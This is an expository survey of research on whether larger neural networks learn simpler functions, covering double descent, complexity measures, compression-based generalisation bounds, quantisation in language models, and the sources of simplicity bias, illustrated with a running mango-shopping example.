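In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) used the *Boolean mean dimension*, which is roughly the number of inputs that interact to determine the output. This measure does not depend on the scale of the output.

Suppose the shopper notes whether a mango is soft (s), brown (b) and fragrant (f), writing +1 for yes and −1 for no. Any score based on these three inputs can be written in exactly one way as a constant plus multiples of s, b, f, sb, sf, bf and sbf. The Boolean mean dimension is the average number of inputs in these terms, with each term weighted by the square of its coefficient:

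M = Σ (number of inputs in the term × coefficient²) / Σ coefficient².

Both sums leave out the constant.

| Score | Written as a sum | Boolean mean dimension |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if soft, −1 if not | s | 1 |
| Total of the three inputs | s + b + f | 1 |
| +1 if at least two inputs are +1, otherwise −1 | ½s + ½b + ½f − ½sbf | 1.5 |
| +1 if an odd number of inputs are +1, otherwise −1 | sbf | 3 |

The total uses all three inputs but has a dimension of 1, because each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The majority rule has four terms of equal weight. Three of them contain one input and the fourth contains three, so its dimension is 1.5, the average number of inputs per term.

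Flipping the inputs one at a time gives the same answer. Flipping softness changes the majority verdict only when the other two inputs disagree, which is half the time. The same is true of each of the other inputs, so the dimension is 3 × ½ = 1.5. In the odd-number rule, every flip changes the verdict, so the dimension is 3. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and therefore 2⁷⁸⁴ possible terms, which is too many to calculate, but researchers can estimate the dimension by flipping pixels in random black-and-white pictures and recording how much the output changes.

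Demyanenko and colleagues measured this dimension in three kinds of network. The simplest had a random first layer and learned to tell odd digits from even ones using 5,000 MNIST images. The second had one hidden layer and learned all ten digits from 20,000 images, 20% of them with noisy labels. The third was a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, with the first stage varied from 1 to 20 filters. In all three, the dimension peaked near the size at which training error reached zero, close to the peak in test error. It then fell and levelled off as the networks grew. In the networks with a random first layer, the peak in dimension was easy to see even with clean labels, though the peak in test error was then less pronounced.

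For the networks with one hidden layer, the group also counted how many randomly chosen pixels had to change before a network misclassified an image it had classified correctly. The count was lowest where the dimension peaked. Below the threshold, a few pixels contributed most to the dimension. Near the peak, the main contribution came from much of the centre of the image, and in larger networks it again came from fewer pixels.

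Random black-and-white pictures look nothing like digits, so a network's behaviour on them might be irrelevant. The group therefore repeated the measurement with other random inputs and with training images with individual pixels replaced. The values changed, but the peak still occurred at the same network width.

They showed theoretically that complexity and test error can also move in opposite directions. They analysed networks with a random first layer learning a rule whose true dimension is 1. With little regularisation, test error and dimension both peak at the threshold. With the best weight penalty for each network size, test error falls steadily as the network grows, but the dimension still rises to a peak before falling. While the dimension is rising, larger networks predict better but learn more complicated functions. At least if this dimension is the measure of simplicity, these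 results are a counterexample to Hubinger's argument, in a footnote, that better predictions must come from a simpler hypothesis. An extremely strong penalty produces a low dimension but poor predictions.

### Heavy label noise

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that test loss can rise again after the second descent when label noise is high enough relative to the amount of data. They call this the *final ascent*. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, test loss followed the usual double descent under a weak weight penalty, but doubling the penalty produced a final ascent. They then asked whether noise also changes how the complexity of the learned function varies with network size.

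For this they trained small convolutional networks of different widths to tell dogs from airplanes in CIFAR-10, once with clean labels and once with 40% label noise. They used three indirect measures of complexity:

- how far the constant terms in the first layer move during training, after adjusting for the learning rate and the size of the network's errors
- how much those constant terms vary during training
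- the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, which Gamba's group also used as an upper limit on slope.

Earlier theorems connect the movement and variation of the constant terms to the Lipschitz constant under certain conditions. With clean labels, all three measures fell as width increased, but they rose with 40% noise.

| Measure | Networks | Training images | Label noise | Change as width increases |
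|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope at training images | Convolutional networks, ResNet18 | CIFAR | Up to 20% | Rises to the threshold, then falls |
| Boolean mean dimension | Random first layer | MNIST, odd or even | 0% and 10% | Rises to near the threshold, then falls |
| Boolean mean dimension | One hidden layer | MNIST, ten digits | 20% | Rises to near the threshold, then falls |
| Boolean mean dimension | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 15% | Rises to near the threshold, then falls |
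| Three indirect measures | Small convolutional networks | CIFAR-10, dogs and airplanes | 0% | Falls |
| Three indirect measures | Small convolutional networks | CIFAR-10, dogs and airplanes | 40% | Rises |

Xue and colleagues present the reversal as suggestive evidence. None of their three measures is the slope of the learned function, and a product of stretching factors can rise even if that function gets smoother. But all three measures moved in the same direction. Beyond the threshold, the product fell in Gamba's experiments, where at most 20% of the labels were noisy, so the choice of measure alone cannot explain the different results.

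Another possibility is that the networks with 40% noise had not yet passed their threshold. Wrong labels move the threshold to larger widths, and complexity normally rises with width until the threshold. Xue and colleagues do not report training errors for these networks, so they may have measured only the usual rise before the peak. That would match the other experiments and would not be evidence about networks that fit their data perfectly.

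If the networks were past the threshold, the reversal is a counterexample to the claim that larger networks learn simpler functions. The wider networks could also compute the smoother functions that the narrower ones learned, so training would have failed to find them.

In the networks tested, with at most about 20% label noise, functions became smoother as width increased beyond the threshold. This evidence is too narrow to support a general claim that larger networks learn simpler functions. Nor is 20% a safe limit in general, since the effect of noise on test loss also depends on the amount of data and the strength of regularisation.

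The reversal is weaker evidence against the claim that simpler functions predict better. In other networks in the same paper, heavy noise made test loss rise with width, as one would expect if roughness also rose. But Xue and colleagues measured complexity and test loss in different experiments, so they do not show that the two rose together.

### Complexity along paths between images

In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a newer measure, the *effective degree*. They gradually blend one training image into another, record the network's output along the way and fit a polynomial to those outputs. An output that changes in a straight line needs only low-degree terms, while one that rises and falls repeatedly needs higher-degree terms. The effective degree is the sum of each coefficient's absolute value times the degree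 of its term, averaged over many pairs of images.

Suppose t runs from −1 at a bad mango to 1 at a good one. Both of these scores start at 0 and end at 1:

0.5 + 0.5t,

0.5 + 0.1t + 0.4(4t³ − 3t).

The straight-line score has an effective degree of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The other score rises to about 0.85, drops to about 0.15 and then rises to 1. Its effective degree is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.3. The expression in brackets is a Chebyshev polynomial, one of a standard set of polynomials that keep the fit numerically stable.

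The group trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay. Networks with a higher effective degree tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. The effective degree tracked this gap better than measures of how sharply the training loss changes with the weights, and better than the norm of the weights, which was negatively correlated with the gap.

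The group also tracked a small transformer as it learned division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The transformer showed *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. The effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked around the time the network began to generalise, and then fell.

These experiments support a link between simplicity and generalisation. They are not evidence that larger networks learn simpler functions, because they compare training settings for one network design, or moments in a single training run, rather than networks of different sizes.

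Another approach is to count the separate regions into which a classifier divides its inputs. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli and colleagues (2022) studied double descent by looking at the borders between classes. Zhang, Li and colleagues think that counting regions usually takes too much computation for large networks.

### What a correlation can establish

Roughness and test error both peak near the threshold in most of these experiments. This supports the idea that large networks predict better because their functions are smoother. If functions had kept getting rougher during the second descent, that would have been evidence against it. A researcher could also use the Boolean mean dimension to check whether a network is near its threshold without a test set because, as Demyanenko and colleagues point out, the measure needs no data.

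But the correlation does not show that smoothness causes better predictions. A network with barely enough weights to fit noisy labels may become both rough and inaccurate for the same reason. In linear regression, for example, fitting the weights can involve dividing by a tiny variation in the measurements, which inflates both the weights and the prediction errors. Testing more widths would not separate these explanations, because roughness and error would still change together with size.

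More informative experiments change the roughness while keeping the size fixed. Demyanenko and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden units first on random labels, then for 200 passes on the correct ones. The longer a network had trained on random labels, the higher its Boolean mean dimension and test error were at the end. Size cannot explain this result, but training on random labels may have harmed the predictions in some other way and raised the dimension as a side effect.

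Zhang, Li and colleagues intervened more directly by penalising effective degree while training a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The table gives the model's average test accuracy over three runs.

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.80% |
| Penalty on slope in the inputs | 87.81% |
| Penalty on effective degree between training images | 90.82% |
| Penalty on effective degree between images of random pixels | 87.31% |

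Reducing the effective degree between real images improved the predictions, which is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be. The penalty may also help in other ways, because it exposes the network to blended images and, in this version, uses the correct labels at the two ends of each path. Accuracy was still 90.00% without those labels, compared with 88.83% for mixup, a common technique that trains on blended images with blended labels.

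Penalising slope, the kind of smoothness that Gamba's group measured, made no difference. Penalising effective degree between images of random pixels instead of real images also removed the benefit. Yet in the ResNet18s, effective degree between random-pixel images correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy almost as strongly as effective degree between real images. A measure can therefore correlate with how well networks generalise even when reducing it during training does not help.

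## Can larger networks be described in fewer bits?

A smooth function can still have a long description, so the measurements of smoothness don't show whether larger networks can be described in fewer bits. If each weight is stored separately at a fixed precision, larger networks take more. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 1.65 million weights, which take up about 53 million bits at 32 bits each. Doubling the width of every layer would roughly quadruple that number.

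But the size of the file is only an upper limit on the description length. Many of a weight's digits are noise, and rounding them away hardly changes the output. Many settings of the weights also compute the same function. For example, the 512 hidden units in a layer can be listed in any order without changing the function. There are 512! possible orders, so the file uses about 3,900 bits to record an order that doesn't affect the output.

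A trained network can also be described by a program that reruns its training. The length of that program is another upper limit on the number of bits needed, and it hardly depends on the size of the network. For CIFAR-10, the labels add only about 166,000 bits to the program if the recipient already has the images.

### What a short description guarantees

Short descriptions limit how far a function's error on new inputs can exceed its training error. For a single function chosen before seeing the data, the chance that its training error on n examples is more than t below its error on new inputs is at most e^(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

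Training chooses a function after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every function it might choose. Suppose a code, also fixed in advance, describes each function in some number of bits K, and no description is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−K) over all functions is at most 1. We can therefore allow each function a failure probability of δ·2^(−K), and the total will not exceed δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ·2^(−K) and solving for t gives the *Occam bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

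true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Suppose the shopper drew up a list of 1,024 possible borders before tasting any mangoes, so naming one takes 10 bits. With δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.41 for 30 mangoes and 0.04 for 3,000. The next table shows this bound for CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and the same δ.

| Description length K | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
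| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 53 million bits (Inception, uncompressed) | 19 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound in the last row is uninformative. The bound becomes useless at about 144,000 bits, or just under 3 bits per training image. The program that rebuilds the network from its training data therefore doesn't give a useful bound, since the labels alone take more bits than that.

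The bound guarantees a small gap when the description is short, but a long description doesn't imply a large gap. The Inception network, for example, had a test error of only 14%. The bound also requires the code to be chosen before anyone sees the data. Otherwise the shopper could give a one-bit name to whichever border happened to fit.

### Compressing a network step by step

To get a useful guarantee for a real network, researchers have to find a short description of it. *PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the Occam bound from single functions to probability distributions over functions. An early success was *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), which compressed networks with standard engineering tools and obtained the first guarantees better than guessing at that scale, though they were far from tight. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds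 So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, got much shorter descriptions by training the network in a form that is easy to compress:

1. Generate the starting weights θ₀ and a matrix P of random numbers from a short seed. Instead of training all the weights, train a much shorter list of numbers w and set the weights to θ₀ + Pw. For CIFAR-10, the best guarantee came from a list of 3,500 numbers.
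2. Allow each number in w only a few values, and continue training so that the network adapts to the rounding. For CIFAR-10 there were seven values, which training also adjusted.
3. Encode w with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common values than for rare ones. Seven equally common values would take 2.81 bits each, or about 9,800 bits for all 3,500 numbers.
4. Add the bits that specify the seven values and their frequencies, here about 200, and a few more for any settings chosen after trying several.
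5. Measure the training error of the compressed network and put it into the bound together with the description length.

The total comes to about 10,000 bits, or 1.2 KB. Using a tighter bound than the one above, Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed an error of at most 58.2% on new CIFAR-10 images, compared with 90% for guessing. On MNIST, a total of 0.4 KB guaranteed an error of at most 11.6%.

These lengths depend heavily on the compression method. When the researchers removed unimportant weights instead of training a short list of numbers, the CIFAR-10 description took 57.8 KB, and the bound guaranteed nothing. The lengths also depend on the data. The researchers compared a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron with 500,000 weights on CIFAR-10, and the convolutional network had the shorter description. After they shuffled the pixels in every image, the convolutional network became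 much harder to compress and lost its advantage.

A network that fits random labels has to store them. Lotfi and colleagues prove that such a network almost always needs about as many bits as the labels themselves, however it is compressed. For CIFAR-10, that is too many bits for a useful generalisation bound.

This kind of guarantee applies to the compressed network, which may be much worse than the original. For 10,000 bits on CIFAR-10, the simple formula allows a gap of 26 percentage points, so more than half of the 58.2% probably comes from the compressed network's mistakes on its training images. *Position* (2025), a critique of such measures, argues that a bound with a large training error may reflect how well the network was compressed more than why the original generalises.

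### Wider networks under the same compression

Lotfi and colleagues also compressed convolutional networks of different widths, from 4 to 192 filters in the first layer, trained on CIFAR-10. Wider networks shrank by a larger factor, but their compressed size still rose slowly with width. The Occam bound gave the best guarantee for a network with 16 filters. That network has only slightly more weights than there are training images, and it is smaller than the networks that predict best in practice.

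The two-part code, which counts the bits needed to describe the model plus those needed to encode the labels with its help, was shortest for larger networks than those that gave the best bound. The raw labels take 20.3 KB, and the best network reduced the total to 8.6 KB, including its own description. Up to a point, widening the network therefore saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the network's description.

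The group also trained ResNet18s of different widths with 20% wrong labels, keeping the length of the list w fixed at 35,000 numbers. As width increased, the guarantee got worse and then better again, much like the test error in double descent. Because the number of trained values was the same at every width, the improvement probably came mainly from a better fit to the training data. The group expected the guarantee to worsen again at still larger widths.

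Lotfi and colleagues doubt that their compression is close to the best possible. They suggest that a method not restricted to weights of the form θ₀ + Pw might find shorter descriptions for larger networks than for smaller ones. Their results therefore show that the lowest upper limit they could find on description length rises with network size, but the length of the shortest possible description may not.

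### Language models that get more data as they grow

Larger language models are usually trained on more data. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the true token, measured in nats of about 1.44 bits each. For a given amount of computation, loss is lowest at about 20 training tokens per weight, so the best number of weights N and number of training tokens D increase together as computation grows. Researchers call models trained at this ratio compute-optimal.

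Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a bound for them. It covers the loss on a new next token, averaged over the contexts in the training text, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and the Occam bound does not apply directly. If each weight is rounded to b bits and V is the number of different tokens, then

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + quantisation gap,

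where C is very nearly (N/D)·b·ln 2. This is the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, so it has the same role as K ln 2/n in the Occam bound.

The terms C ln V and √(2C) are the penalty for limiting the loss on any single token, which the group does by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. Σ measures how widely the losses on individual tokens scatter around the values expected from the model's own probabilities. The quantisation gap is the rise in training loss caused by rounding the weights.

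The group evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text. They left out the largest model, which has 12 billion weights, because rounding to 4 bits failed for it. Σ fell with model size along the fitted curve 0.27 + 8,337·N^(−0.54). The table uses that curve and assumes 4 bits per weight, 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. All figures are in nats.

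| Term | 70 million weights | 6.9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| √(2C) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Σ√C | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Quantisation gap | A fraction of a nat | Smaller |

Only the smaller terms shrink as the model grows. For the small model, about 2.0 of the 2.3 nats in the first three rows don't depend on model size. The guarantee is still far better than guessing, since the training loss is around 2 nats and uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11.

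The guarantee is better for the large model even though its description is longer. At 4 bits per weight, the small model takes 280 million bits and the large one 27.6 billion. The bound depends on the number of bits per training token, which is 0.2 for both models because the large one trained on about a hundred times as much text.

### How much information training adds

The same group also estimated description length without counting weights. They used the prequential method, in which the length is the total loss during training minus the final model's loss on the same tokens. For the compute-optimal Pythia models, the estimate was about 600,000·N^0.5 bits.

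| Weights | Training tokens | 4 bits per weight | Prequential estimate | Prequential bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1.4 billion | 0.28 billion bits | 5.0 billion bits | 3.6 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 27.6 billion bits | 50 billion bits | 0.36 |

The total rises about tenfold as the model grows a hundredfold, so the number of bits per training token falls to a tenth. The prequential description is longer than the rounded file at both sizes. If both trends continued, it would become shorter than the file at between 20 and 30 billion weights, which is larger than any Pythia model. This estimate is uncertain because the exponent relating the total to model size could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.6.

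Finzi and colleagues explain the slow growth with an empirical formula for the loss of language models,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. As training goes on, each new token lowers the loss by less than the one before, so it adds less to the model. Adding up the difference between the loss at each token and the final loss gives a total proportional to D^(1−β), or about D^0.63. This relates the description length to the shape of the training curve, but the group points out that it doesn't explain why the curve has that shape.

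The formula also suggests that a larger model trained on the same text would have a prequential description of the same length. The term A/N^α is constant throughout training, so it cancels when we subtract the final loss, and the remainder depends only on D. This prediction is rough because the formula only approximates the loss during a single training run, but it suggests that the fall in bits per token comes from the additional text and not from the additional weights.

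### Rounding larger and longer-trained models

If larger models store less information in each weight, they should tolerate rougher rounding. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tested this with language models of 30 to 220 million weights, trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They rounded the weights after training and measured the rise in loss, which closely followed

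rise in loss = c · (D^γ₁/N^γ₂) · e^(−P/γ₃),

where P is the number of bits per weight and c and the γs are fitted constants. Since γ₁ and γ₂ were similar, the damage depended mainly on the number of tokens per weight. On the same data, larger models suffered less. But a model of fixed size suffered more the longer it had trained, and past a certain point additional training made the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data compress more information into their weights, so errors in the weights do more harm.

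Tolerating rougher rounding does not make the whole file smaller. According to the formula, doubling the number of weights lowers the bits needed per weight by a fixed amount. If the reduction were half a bit, a model that needed 4 bits per weight would need 3.5 after doubling, and the file would still grow by 75%. For the file to shrink, the bits per weight would have to fall by more than half.

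Other studies agree that larger models withstand rounding better, but disagree about the effect of training time. According to *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), Ouyang and colleagues also found that larger or undertrained models withstand rounding better than fully trained ones. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) reports that the length of training hardly mattered. Versions of the language model RoBERTa from different points in training were fine-tuned to judge how pairs of sentences relate, then rounded to 4 bits. Larger models lost less accuracy, but those that had trained for longer lost about as much as the others. The studies used different measures, and accuracy on one task can stay the same while the loss rises. Kumar and colleagues also trained some of their models on far more text per weight than is compute-optimal.

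Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found one respect in which larger models cope worse with damage. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Some of a model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, raise the score of the right name, while others lower it. When the researchers damage the heads that raise the score, the heads that lower it often weaken too, and other heads may raise it more, which partly offsets the damage.

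The researchers took the heads that raise the score, rounded them to 4 bits, and measured how much of their lost contribution showed up in the final score. The share rose, though not steadily, from 55% in a model with 410 million weights to 91% in one with 12 billion. One reason may be that suppression was weaker in the larger model, so reducing it could offset less of the loss. Before rounding, suppressing heads lowered the score difference between the two names by about 5% of the final difference in the larger model, compared with 25% in the smaller one.

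This does not contradict the finding that larger models tolerate rounding better overall. Gupta and colleagues aimed for similar damage to the heads at every size, so they measured how well a model compensates for damage, not how much damage rounding causes. They also tested only one skill, on sentences built from templates. Still, their result suggests that a rounding method that is harmless in a small model may harm a large one.

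### The volume of good weight settings

Rounding the weights works when a whole region of weight space gives nearly the same loss, so an approximate position within it is enough. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theorem about two-part codes in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They used *singular learning theory*, which studies statistical models in which many weight settings give the same predictions.

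Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best. For small ε, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss exceeds the minimum by w₁² + w₂². The settings within ε form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If w₂ has no effect and the excess loss is w₁², the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½.

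The code describes a model by the share of weight space that its region occupies, which takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. A smaller ε means more bits for the model but fewer for the data. With n examples, the total is shortest when ε is about 1/n, and the model then takes about λ log₂ n bits. For 50,000 examples, that is 15.6 bits for the disc and 7.8 for the strip, ignoring smaller terms. In a model where every weight matters independently, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it is lower, so the number of weights sets only an upper limit on the description length.

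The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights matches the true source of the data exactly. Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between λ and compression on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. At successive points in training, they estimated λ and measured how finely they had to divide the range of each weight to keep the rise in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, the number of bits needed increased linearly with λ. Both rose during training, which supports Kumar and colleagues' finding that longer-trained models are harder to compress. The linear relation holds within each model, so it doesn't show whether λ rises or falls with model size. The estimates of λ also depend on the estimation method's settings, and nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer.

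### Infinitely wide networks

In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) prove that the description of the learned function need not keep getting longer as the network gets wider. They study networks whose output is an average over N units in the last hidden layer. Their learner is Bayesian, so it does not follow gradient descent to a single solution.

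One measure of complexity is based on the share of random weight settings that achieve a given accuracy. As the network's width N grows, this share shrinks like e^(−Ns), where s is the *reduced entropy* of the task. The description length based on this share is therefore about Ns nats, proportional to the width. With s = 2, it is 200 nats for 100 units and 20,000 nats for 10,000 units.

Yet the function itself may have a much shorter description. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that if s grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs, a network whose width is also bounded by a fixed power of that number gives nearly the same output as the infinitely wide one on every input. With thirty yes-or-no inputs, a fixed power such as the cube is 27,000, whereas a table of all the answers would have 2³⁰ entries, about a billion.

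The proof builds the smaller network by sampling hidden units from the infinite one. The data shape these units strongly in only a few directions, which the smaller network has to preserve. In all other directions the units look almost like fresh random ones, so new random numbers can replace their components there with little effect on the output. Conversely, if a small network with moderately sized weights can do the task, then s is small.

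The theorem applies to fully connected networks of fixed depth, with inputs of +1 or −1 and hidden units whose activation function is bounded and has a finite Lipschitz constant. This excludes rectified units, whose output has no upper limit. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training methods behave like their Bayesian learner, or that the moderate widths are small enough to be practical. Within these limits, the theorem sets an upper limit on the description length of what an infinitely wide network learns, but it does not imply that this length falls as networks widen.

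### Bits per weight, bits per token and total bits

Whether description length falls with size depends on what we divide it by and on whether the training data grow too.

| Description length | Training data | Change as networks grow |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed per weight for a given rise in loss | Fixed | Falls |
| Prequential bits per training token | 20 tokens per weight | Falls |
| Total prequential bits | 20 tokens per weight | Rises, roughly as the square root of the number of weights |
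| Total bits after Lotfi and colleagues' compression | Fixed | Rises slowly |
| Total bits from the share of weight settings, in Vaintrob and Hänni's networks | Fixed task | Rises in proportion to width |
| Shortest description of the learned function | Fixed | Unmeasured |

Only the last row is relevant to the claim that larger networks find simpler solutions, which compares networks of different sizes that fit the same training data perfectly. The compute-optimal models were trained on different amounts of data and did not fit it perfectly. Lotfi and colleagues kept the training images the same, but their compressed networks made mistakes on them.

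A closer test would be to train networks of several widths to zero error on one data set, then compress each as far as possible without changing any of its predictions on the training images or on a large set of new ones. If the wider networks compressed to smaller files, that would support the claim but not prove it, because a better method might compress the narrower networks further.

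## Does the simplicity bias come from the architecture or from training?

A network's bias towards simple functions could come from its architecture. If most of the weight settings that fit the training data compute simple functions, almost any method that fits the data will find one. The bias could instead come from training, if most of those settings compute complicated functions but gradient descent tends to find the rare simple ones. In the first case, widening a network helps only if it increases the share of simple functions among the settings that fit the data. In the second, widening could help even if that share stayed the same or shrank, as long as gradient descent got better at finding simple functions.

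### Seven yes-or-no questions

Suppose the shopper asks seven yes-or-no questions about each mango. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of answers, and a rule labels each set good or bad, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If someone picked 100 million rules at random, with every rule equally likely each time, the chance of picking any rule twice would be below one in 10²².

Random weights give a very different result. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied networks of rectified units with yes-or-no inputs in 2018. As Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) recount in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, they found that the probability of getting a rule f from random weights obeys roughly

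P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the rule's complexity and a and b are constants. The probabilities hardly depended on how they drew the weights. The formula is an upper limit, so complicated rules have to be rare, but a simple rule can be rare too.

Both groups used a Lempel–Ziv measure, which comes from file compression, as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. It goes through the list of 128 labels and counts the new patterns, so 128 identical labels score very low and 128 coin tosses score high.

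Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random weight settings for a network with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units, which can express every rule. With their most strongly biased weights, each level of complexity was about equally likely. The number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the probability of each rule must roughly halve.

Suppose there are a hundred levels of complexity, each with a probability of 1% shared equally among its rules. If the lowest level contains only "every mango is good" and "no mango is good", each rule has a probability of 0.5%, about 10³⁶ times what it would have if all rules were equally likely. In a level with a billion rules, each rule has a probability of 10⁻¹¹.

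### Weakening the bias

Valle-Pérez's group could not change the bias towards simple rules much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalised. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by using tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve. They drew the weights from a bell curve and increased its standard deviation from 1 to 8. Larger weights make the output more sensitive to small changes in the input and weaken the bias.

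The group estimated that at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule. But complicated rules are so numerous that random weights nearly always produced one.

They then trained networks from both kinds of starting weights on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the true rule was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors. They usually learned a rule more complicated than the true one, whereas the strongly biased networks most often learned a simpler one. When the true rule was very complicated, both did badly.

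The group also discarded every learned rule above a chosen complexity. The unbiased learner did best with a limit just high enough to allow the true rule, and its error rose steadily as the limit increased. The strongly biased networks did about equally well at any limit, because they rarely learned complicated rules anyway.

Larger starting weights also change how training proceeds, so these comparisons don't prove that the simplicity bias comes from the architecture. But Mingard and colleagues could predict fairly accurately which rules training would find. They used only how often each rule appears under random weights and an estimate of how likely a rule with a given error rate is to fit the training set. If gradient descent had a strong bias of its own on these tasks, the prediction should have failed.

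### How gradient descent chooses a fit

In linear regression, the simplicity bias comes from training rather than from the model. Gradient descent starting from zero ends at the smallest-norm fit, and an example with one mango and two weights shows how much this depends on the starting point.

Suppose the mango's measurements are 1 and 2 and its sweetness score is 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly. Each correction changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), with a norm of about 2.2. Training from (2, −1) ends at (3, 1), with a norm of about 3.2. The starting weights (2, −1) contribute nothing to this mango's predicted score, so training never removes them, even though they affect predictions for other mangoes.

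The shopper could also draw both weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero and keep the first pair that fits almost exactly. Repeating this search would give pairs scattered along the line of perfect fits, with an average of (1, 2). Gradient descent from zero ends at that average every time, while a random fit adds an arbitrary multiple of (2, −1). With a hundred measurements of the mango, a random fit would be arbitrary in 99 directions. Both methods use the same model and data, so the difference comes entirely from how they find a fit.

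### Simple patterns first

Deep networks have no equally general theorem, but experiments show that they tend to learn simple patterns early in training. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with no regularisation to train networks on tasks such as telling animals from objects in CIFAR-10. They asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain.

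To find out, they measured how many bits of information the network's prediction gives about the true label, and how many it still gives once the linear classifier's prediction is known. The difference is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains.

Early in training, a linear classifier could explain most of a network's performance. In one task, networks had to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. By the time a network performed as well as a linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80% of its performance. A random classifier with equally informative outputs would have explained only 31%. The amount explained then stayed about the same, even when training continued until the network fitted every example. The network therefore kept what it had learned early on and added more complicated patterns to it. Its decision boundary need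 not have been straight at any point, but its classifications mostly agreed with those of a straight boundary.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found a similar order by editing images. In one test, they changed the brightness and colour values at each pixel to match the range in another class. A dog edited to match goldfish gets slightly redder fur but still looks like a dog. Between about 16 and 4,000 training steps, the networks tended to assign such images to the new class, most often at around 500 steps. Later they relied more on how pixels combine and stopped making this error. Pythia language models also went through a stage of relying on the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens.

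If a network learns simple patterns first, then changes that early solution only as much as the remaining examples require, this could help explain why it can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise. But the order of learning doesn't show whether the bias comes from the architecture or from training. If most settings of the weights produce simple functions, gradient descent would probably find simple functions first even if it didn't favour them.

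### Guess and check

Researchers can tell the two accounts apart by finding weights without gradient descent. They draw all the weights at random, check whether the network fits every training example, and repeat until one does. If these networks predict as well as trained ones, the architecture is enough to explain why they generalise. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) called this method "guess and check". It also proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more of the weight space than those that don't.

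The method works only for tiny training sets. A coin toss for each label would match 16 yes-or-no labels about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 labels about once in four billion. Chiang and colleagues therefore used 2 to 32 training images, drawn from two classes at a time in MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their LeNet, an early convolutional design, had more than 10,000 weights and could fit the training images perfectly while misclassifying 10,000 test images. Random fits seldom did that badly. The group reported that these fits performed about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, and did better as the network got wider.

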